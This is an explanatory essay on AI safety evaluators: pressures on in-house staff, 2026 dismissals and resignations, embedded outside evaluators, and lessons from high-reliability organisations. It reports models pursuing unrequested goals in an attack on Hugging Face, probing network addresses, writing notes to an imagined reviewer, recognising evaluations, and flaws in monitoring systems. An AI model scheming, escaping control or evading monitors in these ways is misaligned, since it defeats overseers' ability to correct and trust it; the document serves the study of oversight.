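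Fear of losing their posts also discourages evaluators from objecting. Skilled evaluators can usually find another job quickly. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, joined Anthropic within two weeks of resigning. But an evaluator who leaves can't easily replace her access to the models and her influence over what happens to them. This gives people who care about safety a respectable reason to keep quiet, since they can tell themselves that they should save their objections for something worse. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline in 2024 for employees' concerns. Anonymity is of limited use to an evaluator, though, if only three people ran the test.

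### When evaluators overstate

Evaluators can also overstate the danger. They may exaggerate because they expect developers to discount whatever they write. A frightening result also gets more attention from the press and other safety researchers than a reassuring one.

In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticised research on "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp*, compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It argued that researchers in both fields relied too much on anecdotes, described behaviour in human terms and lacked a clear theory to test. The attack on Hugging Face a year later showed that models could cause real damage while pursuing something nobody had asked for, so the worry had substance, but the criticism of the methods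 still stands. If an evaluator writes that a model "wanted to escape" when the transcript shows that it tried several network addresses, the developers may dispute the wording and ignore what the model did.

People who warn of a danger can also lose credibility when nothing bad follows. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of its GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse, and some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The episode made later warnings easier to mock, though it doesn't prove that the caution was wrong.

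Even careful evaluators will raise many false alarms if real problems are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they examine 1,000 possible problems, of which 50 are real, and that their tests flag 90% of the real ones and 10% of the others. They will raise 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, so developers will find that about two in three warnings are false. If the evaluators make their tests more sensitive, flagging 98% of the real problems and 30% of the others, they will raise 49 true alarms and 285 false ones.

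The extra sensitivity lets evaluators find four more real problems, but it may make the company less safe. If developers acted on 90% of warnings before and only 60% afterwards, they would deal with about 29 real problems instead of about 40. Evaluators can limit this drop by stating how confident they are in each finding and publicly withdrawing those that prove wrong. Seeing a colleague retract a warning gives developers more reason to believe the next one.

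### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In August 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI staff said competition had crowded out safety work. In late September, The New York Times reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack on Hugging Face to say that the newest models weren't being monitored properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed.

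The reporters had seen messages, so this account is stronger than one based only on memory. According to DT Next, employees had also asked about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety, and said that executives dismissed their questions or acted too slowly. Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, were responsible for many everyday security decisions.

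An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company took every security concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some development. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

The article doesn't say whether the two employees were evaluators. It also doesn't show that the measures they wanted would have prevented the attack, although OpenAI's later changes included better monitoring. The executives' reported reply is more telling, because they don't seem to have disputed the employees' concern, only to have treated the release date as fixed. If so, a better-written warning would have made little difference.

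### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's outside inquiry. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI does not seem to have dismissed any of them over a particular test result, so the case is relevant to evaluators mainly because of what the three researchers' colleagues learned from it.

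The dispute began with a proposal that Balesni and others made during the summer. They wanted AI companies to agree not to build models that hide their written reasoning from the people who monitor them. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the non-profit Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

On 1 September, The Information published an article about a technique that reportedly made Astra more powerful while revealing less of its reasoning. OpenAI began a leak investigation. According to the Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages on the Signal app to disappear. Investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, which he denies. A week later, OpenAI called the three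 into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she was fired for opening an executive's email, using access she had asked the company to remove nearly a year earlier. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they got no written explanation.

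OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on sensitive information. Its statement of 9 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), refers to a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described. The company denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR, whose article KJZZ republished, that the three had broken its policies more than once and their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said using Signal was not the only reason, and it had no problem with Wang's email access in itself. It has not publicly said what the other violations were.

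Outsiders can't settle this from the public record. OpenAI may have good legal reasons not to publish evidence about former employees, and a company may reasonably keep its model designs secret. Even Anthropic's agreement to give METR wide access excludes model architectures. But a company that wanted to punish critics could make the same statement. The researchers have an obvious interest in how the story looks, so their published reasons aren't conclusive either.

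Whoever is right, an OpenAI employee who can't tell what Korbak did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, and the safest course is to talk less to outsiders. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns. This is second-hand and comes from one side of the dispute, but it is what one would expect when staff don't understand why a colleague was punished.

In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. The commentator thezvi, who largely sides with the researchers, calls clear rules on this an early test of OpenAI's commitment, because agreeing is easy. The same post mentions Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says OpenAI fired him in 2024 on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. OpenAI has denied that those concerns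 led to his dismissal.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end outside oversight. The company reached agreement with four outside assessors in November, so outside oversight hasn't ended altogether. It is harder to find out whether staff will speak to these assessors as freely as Korbak spoke to METR.

### Resignations over safety

Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, writing that its safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time. Sam Altman replied that he agreed the company had much more to do. Kokotajlo told Fortune that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term safety of advanced AI had left by that August, and that there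 was a "chilling effect" on publishing research about the risks (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024). Miles Brundage, who left that October, also found the limits on publication too tight, though he thought it reasonable for companies to have some.

David Robinson's departure in the autumn of 2026 bears more directly on evaluation. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he had helped draft the preparedness framework and led the writing of the company's safety reports, so he knew how findings reached the public. In an essay for The Atlantic, he blamed a culture that starts from optimism about solving problems as they arise. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports his argument that "the time for trial and error is over" and that AI needs safeguards more like those in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds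 back models when it needs to slow down. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* adds that the company cited its expanded work with outside evaluators and its improved real-time monitoring.

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, also left Anthropic in February 2026 and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", as Tech Brew (2026) reported. Jacob Coxon resigned from the company that September, days after METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, and warned publicly that some AI researchers think their products might wipe out humanity.

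Most of these people objected to priorities, pace or secrecy, and their public statements rarely describe a specific finding that someone watered down. Resignations are therefore weak evidence about how honestly companies report test results. They also don't show how many people stayed because a manager listened. When the person who wrote a company's last 12 safety reports leaves, the company loses someone who knew what the earlier drafts contained.

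### Objections at other companies, and some that worked

Google had a similar dispute in 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team, left after managers asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google staff from it. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later, Google dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files outside the company. Mitchell had been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Both were ethics researchers, not pre-release evaluators, but here too the company and its critics disagreed about whether a confidentiality rule was the real reason for a dismissal.

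Some objections succeed only after employees take them outside the company. Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the company's image generator in his own time and found that it produced violent and sexualised pictures. He reported this internally in December 2023. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, whose model the product used, and Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete an open letter he had posted. In March 2024, he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board. Within days, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts he had complained about.

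Other objections succeed inside the company. When staff at Anthropic noticed Claude Mythos Preview writing notes to an imagined reviewer, the company discarded three days of training. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns, according to DT Next. It announced the decision, which meant giving up a valuable release, within about a week of the three dismissals. An evaluator there could reasonably conclude that it is safe to report a bad test result to her managers but risky to discuss it with anyone else.

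## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

A company can't free its own evaluators from all of these pressures, because it employs them, but it can let in embedded evaluators, who are employed by an outside body and work inside the lab with access like an employee's. METR made the first such visit in March 2026, when it sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to host outside evaluators for longer.

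One argument for outside auditing is that readers of a system card otherwise have to take the company's word for which tests it ran, how hard it tried and what it left out. Even honest in-house evaluators can't prove to the public that they are honest. Lawmakers have begun to respond. According to Charnock and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice calls for independent external evaluators, and Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Companies also look harder when an outsider is about to read their records, which is how Anthropic found its fourth break-in.

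### What evaluators learn from being inside

Most outside testers reach a model through an API, which lets them send prompts and read replies over the internet. For its June 2026 tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final model, a version without its guardrails, the model's raw written reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. This is generous access for measuring what a model can do, but a tester with an API can't directly see what OpenAI's staff let the model do on the company's own network, or who reads the alerts when it misbehaves. METR also worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

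METR's evaluator at Anthropic tested the systems that monitor the company's internal agents and found flaws in them. METR described one flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and Anthropic fixed another within 24 hours of hearing about it. METR (2026) said that none of the flaws severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. This assessment is useful because readers previously relied mostly on Anthropic's own account of how well its monitoring worked.

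Embedded evaluators can also examine how a model changed during training. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 in which the share of cases where the model wrote that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20% during reinforcement learning. Sometimes a worrying tendency grows during training and then becomes hidden because the model has learned to word its reasoning innocuously. A tester who receives only the released model cannot tell that this happened. In-house tests can also miss serious problems. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model called Hacker-Opus, though the model was very willing to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

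Staff can tell on-site evaluators things that nobody wrote down, such as which alerts they have learned to ignore. Evaluators can also ask follow-up questions when an answer doesn't make sense. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research asked how OpenAI had compiled its data, then requested a more complete set of transcripts. They could have asked for both by email, but a company is more likely to show sensitive records to someone using a company laptop in its own office.

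### Seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a company and its evaluators need to settle, preferably before anyone arrives.

The paper recommends that outside evaluators cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls that restrict those agents, and the alignment of the models. For monitoring, evaluators would check whether the monitors cover the activity that matters, whether they identify harm, and whether a suitable person reviews the alerts in time. METR's published account of its Anthropic visit doesn't mention testing how staff handled alerts. This gap is significant because OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face attack were lost at that stage.

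The paper recommends that evaluators combine information from systems, people and documents. Suppose a written policy says that staff review every serious alert within an hour. The evaluator can read the policy, measure the delays in the alert queue, and ask the person on duty what happens overnight. Any one of these sources could mislead her on its own. Her presence may also change what she sees, since employees may censor themselves or move awkward discussions to channels she can't read.

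Fixing the length of a visit in advance makes costs predictable but limits evaluators' freedom to follow up surprises. The Hugging Face investigation was planned for two days on site but took six. The paper favours a continuous presence, because companies change their models and monitoring so often that findings soon go out of date. In the United States, the nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and a banking regulator keeps examiners on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. These inspectors and examiners have legal authority, whereas evaluators work inside an AI company only with its permission. Evaluators also tend to befriend the staff they share an office with for years, so the paper suggests having colleagues who work elsewhere review the embedded evaluators' findings.

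A company that chooses when evaluators make a temporary visit may invite them when it expects good results. A fixed schedule gives it time to clean up problems before they arrive, and visits triggered by incidents depend on the company admitting that an incident has happened. Inspectors of restaurants and nuclear sites avoid these problems by turning up unannounced, but that is hard to arrange when every visitor needs vetting, a company laptop and perhaps an escort.

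The contract should settle access, the handling of secrets, conflicts of interest and legal protection. The paper suggests a safe harbour, in which the company promises not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope. It also suggests a cooling-off period before an evaluator can join the company or one of its rivals. Some senior US bank examiners must similarly wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

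Public reporting can range from nothing to a detailed report. The paper recommends a detailed report at least every quarter, with the evaluators in control of the text. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings it dislikes, and the evaluators would say whether the cuts affected their conclusions. The paper also discusses an exit clause that would let the company block publication altogether. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but if the company used the clause, the public would learn only that a review had happened and might be wrongly reassured.

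METR's public report on its Anthropic visit describes no formal procedure for evaluators to follow if the company ignores them. The paper recommends sending findings to a named senior employee responsible for safety, then taking serious or unresolved ones to the board. It suggests that the worst cases should eventually go to a government body, but notes that this will be difficult while companies take part voluntarily.

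The recommendations are sensible but rest on little direct experience. When the paper came out, it could draw on only two short engagements at AI companies, and no outsider seems to have tested a company's controls on its agents in this way. The paper's conclusion that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks therefore rests mostly on comparisons with other industries.

### Apollo's four claims

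Apollo Research, which studies scheming, has a narrower design. Its evaluators test specific claims that a company would have to defend in order to say that its models aren't secretly working against it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four that Apollo will test at OpenAI:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions.
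2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did reason about it, that reasoning would be detectable.

Each claim covers a weakness in another. A model might pass every test because it recognises tests, so Apollo also looks at how it behaved in real work. It might seem to behave well in real work because it hides what it does, so Apollo asks whether anyone would notice. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth claim, because a clean record in tests and internal use is much less reassuring if a model can scheme without leaving readable traces.

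This design makes it easy to see what the evaluators did and didn't establish. Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and another on the remaining three claims, and each will list the questions Apollo could not assess. The drawback is that no one has to look for problems outside the four claims. For example, neither an overloaded team that dismisses alerts nor a test environment that someone had mistakenly connected to the internet would contradict any of them.

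Apollo had asked for more access than it got. A summary of its October proposal, listed in Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), says evaluators need "persistent, deep access" to verify the claims, but Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lasts four months.

### The pilots and agreements of 2026

OpenAI hosted two separate groups of outsiders that summer, one for the Hugging Face investigation and one to test the company's internal monitoring. The monitoring test was carried out by one researcher each from METR and Redwood and ran from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new flaws, and that OpenAI says it has since patched those affecting its production safeguards. The evaluators had not verified the patches. They examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI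 was expanding it while they worked.

The two groups had different disclosure rights. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the Hugging Face investigators could tell readers that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they said so. In the monitoring pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had cut. They had agreed to this, explaining that the pilot was never meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. Readers therefore need to check the terms of each evaluation, even when the evaluators and host are the same.

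In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting an outside team with ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its own risk assessors. Anthropic now has three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and six METR researchers have the highest. It also has a paid arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Amodei's commitment, and in November the company signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Goodfire is a company that studies the computations inside models, and Transluce is a non-profit research lab.

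The table gives Anthropic's publication terms as Amodei proposed them, according to Charnock and colleagues, and Apollo's as Apollo itself stated them.

| Arrangement | Staff | Length | Access | Funding | Right to publish | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, monitoring pilot | One from each | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | METR takes no payment | Broad summary only | OpenAI could cut sensitive information |
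| Anthropic's outside evaluators | Six from METR at the highest of three tiers | Ongoing | Comparable to in-house risk assessors, without model architectures | METR takes no payment; Accenture is paid | Evaluators' own findings | Security, legal, commercial and third-party secrets, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six | Four months | Agreed claims, models and periods; approved staff | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | Two reports | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
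| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | First phase | Model internals during training | Commercial company | Findings as the work proceeds | Confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI, November agreement | METR staff | First phase | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR takes no payment | Findings | Confidential information |
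| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce staff | First phase | OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Non-profit | Findings | Confidential information |

These people have quite different jobs, even though OpenAI calls them all embedded assessors. Within its chosen training run, METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed, which is close to an audit. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may still make the models safer, but it shouldn't count for much as independent oversight.

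Apollo's publication rights are better than those in the summer monitoring pilot, with an important exception. If an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that her team closed a batch of alerts without reading them, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers might still not learn what was left out. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

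### Objections to embedding

Critics of the November agreements mostly complain that OpenAI promised employee-like access and delivered less. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

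Evaluators would learn from Slack about worries they hadn't thought to ask about, though OpenAI is right that these are early days and a pilot has to start somewhere. The more serious problem is that the host company can decide how much access to give and whether to renew it. A contract protects evaluators while it lasts, and a public promise makes it embarrassing to remove them, but neither helps if a company never invites evaluators in. Charnock and colleagues point out that voluntary assessment exposes the companies that agree to it while shielding those that refuse, which is a good reason to make it compulsory eventually.

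There are also very few evaluators for the amount of material. The three people on the Hugging Face investigation had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine. To read every entry in six days, each of them would have had to read about 67,000 a day. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, and spent roughly $400,000 on computing. But if the six people in Apollo's pilot work full-time for four months, they will put in about 17 times as many hours as the two researchers in the summer monitoring pilot did.

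Evaluators can test a company's claim that it handles alerts properly by checking a few hundred chosen at random, but a sample that size is not enough to find the single transcript that matters among millions. Much of the outside work falls to METR. In just over six weeks from late September, it published a pre-release evaluation of one Anthropic model, reviews of two sections of an Anthropic risk report, and the account of its OpenAI pilot. METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, so its main shortage is probably people with the right skills, whom AI companies also want to hire.

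Commercial ties are a worry even when the evaluators are scrupulous. Accenture helps other businesses adopt Anthropic's models, so it has a reason to want Anthropic to do well beyond any evaluation fee. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned it down, which counts in its favour, but an evaluator that might be sold to the company it evaluates has a conflict of interest.

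Refusing payment only partly solves the problem, because METR still needs companies to give it access. An evaluator that can't work without access may be nearly as reluctant to offend a company as one that depends on its fees. Charnock and colleagues would rule out significant commercial ties and payments that depend on the result, and would require evaluators to disclose other conflicts. They wouldn't exclude everyone with a past connection to an AI company, because hardly anyone qualified would be left. Companies could also pay into a common fund that chose the evaluators, so that no company could punish a harsh report by hiring someone else.

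The companies mainly fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. METR has people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete fiercely, and a researcher can learn a useful technique without copying a document. Suspicion is already a problem. OpenAI's investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on the Hugging Face inquiry, of a leak, which he denies.

An evaluator on site can be less of a security risk than a remote one. In the monitoring pilot, the evaluators used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. Remote testing needs login details that attackers can steal. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a METR key, though only for publicly available models, and METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. A company's own researchers can often leave for a competitor within weeks, taking everything they remember, so an evaluator with a one-year cooling-off period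 might be safer than an employee. METR could reduce the remaining risk by sending different people to each company.

None of these agreements is known to let an evaluator stop a launch or a training run, so for now only the company can decide to delay one. The companies have fixed bugs that evaluators found, but they had their own reasons to want those bugs fixed. Their willingness to act on findings would be tested much more if an evaluator found, a week before a launch, that a valuable model needed another month of work. A quarterly report could come out after customers were already using the model. Embedded evaluators can still make it harder for executives to claim later that they weren't told about a problem, and regulators could act on what the evaluators publish.

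### What embedding means for in-house evaluators

An embedded evaluator can help an in-house one. If a manager keeps dismissing an in-house evaluator's result as a fluke, it helps a lot if an outsider reruns the test and gets the same result. Outsiders can also make in-house reports more candid, even if they write nothing themselves, because a manager tempted to change "6 of 20 attempts" to "some attempts" has to consider that someone from METR may have read the transcripts.

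In-house staff can also help outside evaluators do better work, because they know which tests are weak and which questions management hopes no one will ask. But staff who share this knowledge take a risk. After the dispute over Tomek Korbak's dismissal, anyone who takes on such a role will want written rules on what to share, approved by someone senior.

Embedding could also give staff a second channel for concerns their managers have ignored. OpenAI's terms with Apollo make this a poor channel, because an employee who isn't on the approved list can't have a substantive conversation with the evaluators in confidence. The people who most need to talk may be the least likely to be on the list. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping unrelated secrets from visitors, but it could protect them by limiting the subjects staff may discuss, while still letting anyone who works on a model's safety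 speak to the evaluators without telling a manager first.

A company might also use outside evaluators as a reason to cut its own team. Executives looking for savings could reasonably ask why they should pay for their own evaluators, especially if the outsiders are free. Managers might become less careful, trusting the outsiders to catch whatever they miss. OpenAI lost several safety staff in the same autumn that it signed its agreements with outside assessors, but there is no evidence that one led to the other.

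Outside evaluators would be a poor substitute for a strong in-house team. Apollo's six researchers will spend four months on four claims about one kind of danger, while in-house evaluators have to test every release for every kind. Outsiders also rely on in-house evaluators to explain the systems, assemble the records and follow up on fixes after the outsiders leave, so a weaker internal team would make the outside assessment worse too. To guard against this, embedded evaluators could report each quarter how many in-house evaluators the company employs, how long they had with each model, and how many of their requests for more time the company refused.

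## What high-reliability research found and how far it fits an AI lab

Outside evaluators can examine an AI company for a few months at a time, but its own staff have to catch dangers every day. Research on high-reliability organisations is largely about how ordinary staff catch dangers in places where a mistake can kill people. It began in the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley, with the political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin.

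The Berkeley group was partly responding to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. The group found his argument convincing, but noticed that several organisations with such technologies were doing much better than it predicted.

### Three years on aircraft carriers

The group studied US air traffic control, a Californian power company's grid and later its nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon, and two Navy aircraft carriers, the *Enterprise* and the *Carl Vinson*. *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011) explains that the group deliberately picked organisations it already believed to be reliable, and never meant to take a large sample and test which ones qualified.

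In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts recalls that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little value at first because the researchers didn't know enough to ask good questions. Instead, they went to sea to watch the work, for five to ten days at a time over three years. One might work on the flight deck while another observed the bridge and the third learned from the tower how to launch and recover aircraft. They published little about their methods, which makes the findings hard for others to check.

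The best-known findings come from aircraft carriers. Before an aircraft lands, the crew must set four engines to suit its weight and speed. These engines control the cables that catch the aircraft. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how separate teams set the engines by hand while as many as a dozen people listened for mistakes. By April 1987, the *Enterprise* had caught aircraft 250,000 times, which took about a million settings. No recorded setting error had led to the loss of an aircraft, even though many of the crew were about 20 years old and new to the ship.

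The researchers also saw that time pressure could undo some of this. The Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's preparation to save money, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the risks to people and equipment visibly rose. Rochlin and colleagues called the Navy a "can-do" organisation that was reluctant to say "we're not ready" until the situation was already bad. An evaluation team with three days left for retesting is under similar pressure.

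### Four of the five principles

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe condensed the findings into five principles in *Managing the Unexpected* (2007). Preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify and sensitivity to operations help people notice trouble early. Commitment to resilience and deference to expertise help them contain it. The book illustrates the principles with a planned burn that violated several of them. In May 2000, a crew set out to clear 300 acres at Cerro Grande, New Mexico, of grass and debris that might feed a bigger fire. The burn escaped, destroyed 235 homes and did $1 billion of damage.

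*Preoccupation with failure* means treating a small lapse as a possible symptom of something larger. In the two weeks before Cerro Grande, four planned fires nearby escaped. Evaluators and developers could apply the principle by keeping a shared log of odd results, including those that turned out to be bugs, and having someone check it for patterns. The people who responded to the July crash at OpenAI might have learned from such a log that colleagues had seen agents using a message board in May. Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work* describes people in these organisations as assuming "that each day will be a bad day", but warns that this is hard to sustain. Even the carriers didn't manage it completely, since their crews kept no record of wrong settings that they corrected in time.

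The Cerro Grande fire also shows why Weick and Sutcliffe recommend a *reluctance to simplify*. The burn boss, who was in charge, rated each difficulty from 1 to 3 on a scale he had found online. The correct scores were 1, 3 and 5, but nobody at five federal agencies had noticed the mistake. His total put the burn at low to moderate complexity instead of moderate to high, which was beyond what he was qualified to lead. Nobody rated it again on the day. A verdict that a model is "below the threshold" can mislead in the same way, because it leaves out how close the model came and how hard the evaluators tried. Evaluators could attach to each verdict a list of changes that would make it invalid, and developers could check the list before release.

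*Sensitivity to operations* means paying attention to what is happening now, whether or not it was planned. Experienced sailors on a carrier half-listen to several radio channels and react at once to anything out of the routine. In a lab, an evaluator might follow the training team's daily discussion and read a few raw transcripts each morning, and developers might sit in on tests of their own model. AI systems produce far more text than anyone can read, so automated monitors have to check most of it. But staff who never read transcripts will find it hard to tell when a monitor is missing something.

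An organisation with a *commitment to resilience* expects some things to go wrong and prepares to recover. Aircraft carriers run some units below capacity so that one can take over another's work. An AI lab might keep a few evaluators and some computing power unassigned, because a team with every hour booked can't investigate a surprise without dropping another test. It could also rehearse shutting down a model. A rehearsal might have helped OpenAI's staff in July 2026, when they overlooked a checkpoint while shutting down the models behind the Hugging Face attack.

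### Deference to expertise

The fifth principle would change relations between evaluators and developers the most. Roberts says these organisations make routine decisions through the normal hierarchy, but in emergencies and very busy periods, whoever has the relevant expertise decides, regardless of rank.

On the carriers, even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations if something looked wrong, without asking anyone first. His superiors might criticise his judgement afterwards, but they didn't punish him for being wrong, and they often congratulated him publicly if he was right. Officers from different units negotiated the next day's flight plan, and a senior officer gave a direct order only when they couldn't agree.

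At Cerro Grande, by contrast, the burn boss knew how badly he needed help but couldn't order it. At three in the morning, he asked a dispatcher for 20 fresh firefighters. The dispatcher said he couldn't approve the request and would have to ask his supervisor, who came in at seven. A dispute over who would pay followed. The crew arrived at eleven, and two hours later the fire was out of control.

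In an AI lab, it's often unclear who knows most about a problem. Suppose an agent under test starts contacting an unfamiliar server at night. An infrastructure engineer can say whether the server belongs to the company, and a security specialist can say whether the traffic looks like an attack. An evaluator can say whether earlier versions of the model did the same, and a developer can say whether training could have rewarded it. To defer to expertise, the manager on call would have to find these people and act on what they say, even if all of them are junior.

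Evaluators wouldn't win every dispute under this principle. If a dispute is about whether a scoring program has a bug, the developer who wrote it probably knows best. If it is about whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work, a biologist two years out of her doctorate may know more than anyone else at the lab, including the chief scientist.

Developers could also abuse the principle by claiming every decision on the grounds that they know the model best. But someone can be very good at making a model more capable and have spent very little time on how it might cause harm. The lab should therefore decide what kind of expertise counts for which question before any launch is in dispute.

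Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the theory puts too much trust in front-line staff. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that staff who ignore procedures sometimes prevent an accident and sometimes cause one, and that usually only hindsight shows which they have done. The carrier rule works because it only lets a junior sailor call off a landing, which is almost always safe in an empty stretch of ocean. But a pilot who calls off a landing at a busy airport may fly into the path of an aircraft taking off.

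Given this objection, the rule would work better in a lab for pausing a test run than for restarting one. Pausing is usually safe and loses only computing time, so a lab could let any employee who sees something strange do it. Whoever decides to restart the run needs to know about every earlier warning. In July 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face came after OpenAI staff had rebuilt the crashed service and resumed testing. A lab could require an evaluator, a security specialist and an infrastructure engineer to agree before a run restarts.

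Withdrawing a model from customers could cause harm, as stopping traffic at a busy airport could, because a hospital may be relying on the model. Postponing a launch looks more like calling off a landing at sea, although executives who fear that a less careful competitor will get ahead would dispute that waiting is safe.

### Objections to the theory

Leveson also objects to how the Berkeley group chose its cases. If researchers study only organisations with good safety records, they can't tell whether the habits they find caused those records, because badly run carriers might have had the same habits. Roberts accepts that most research in the field still selects its cases by their success, and finds it disconcerting that "high reliability" has become a "marketing label".

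The group's defence is that almost everyone else was studying disasters, and someone had to describe how hazardous work goes right. They didn't intend to give advice, and Rochlin would have preferred to call the organisations "reliability-seeking". This is a fair defence, but it doesn't help a company work out whether copying aircraft carriers will make it safer.

Nobody can say how much of the fall in the Navy's aircraft losses came from the way crews worked together. The Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, but by 2015 it also had far fewer aircraft, and engineers had introduced angled flight decks and better landing systems.

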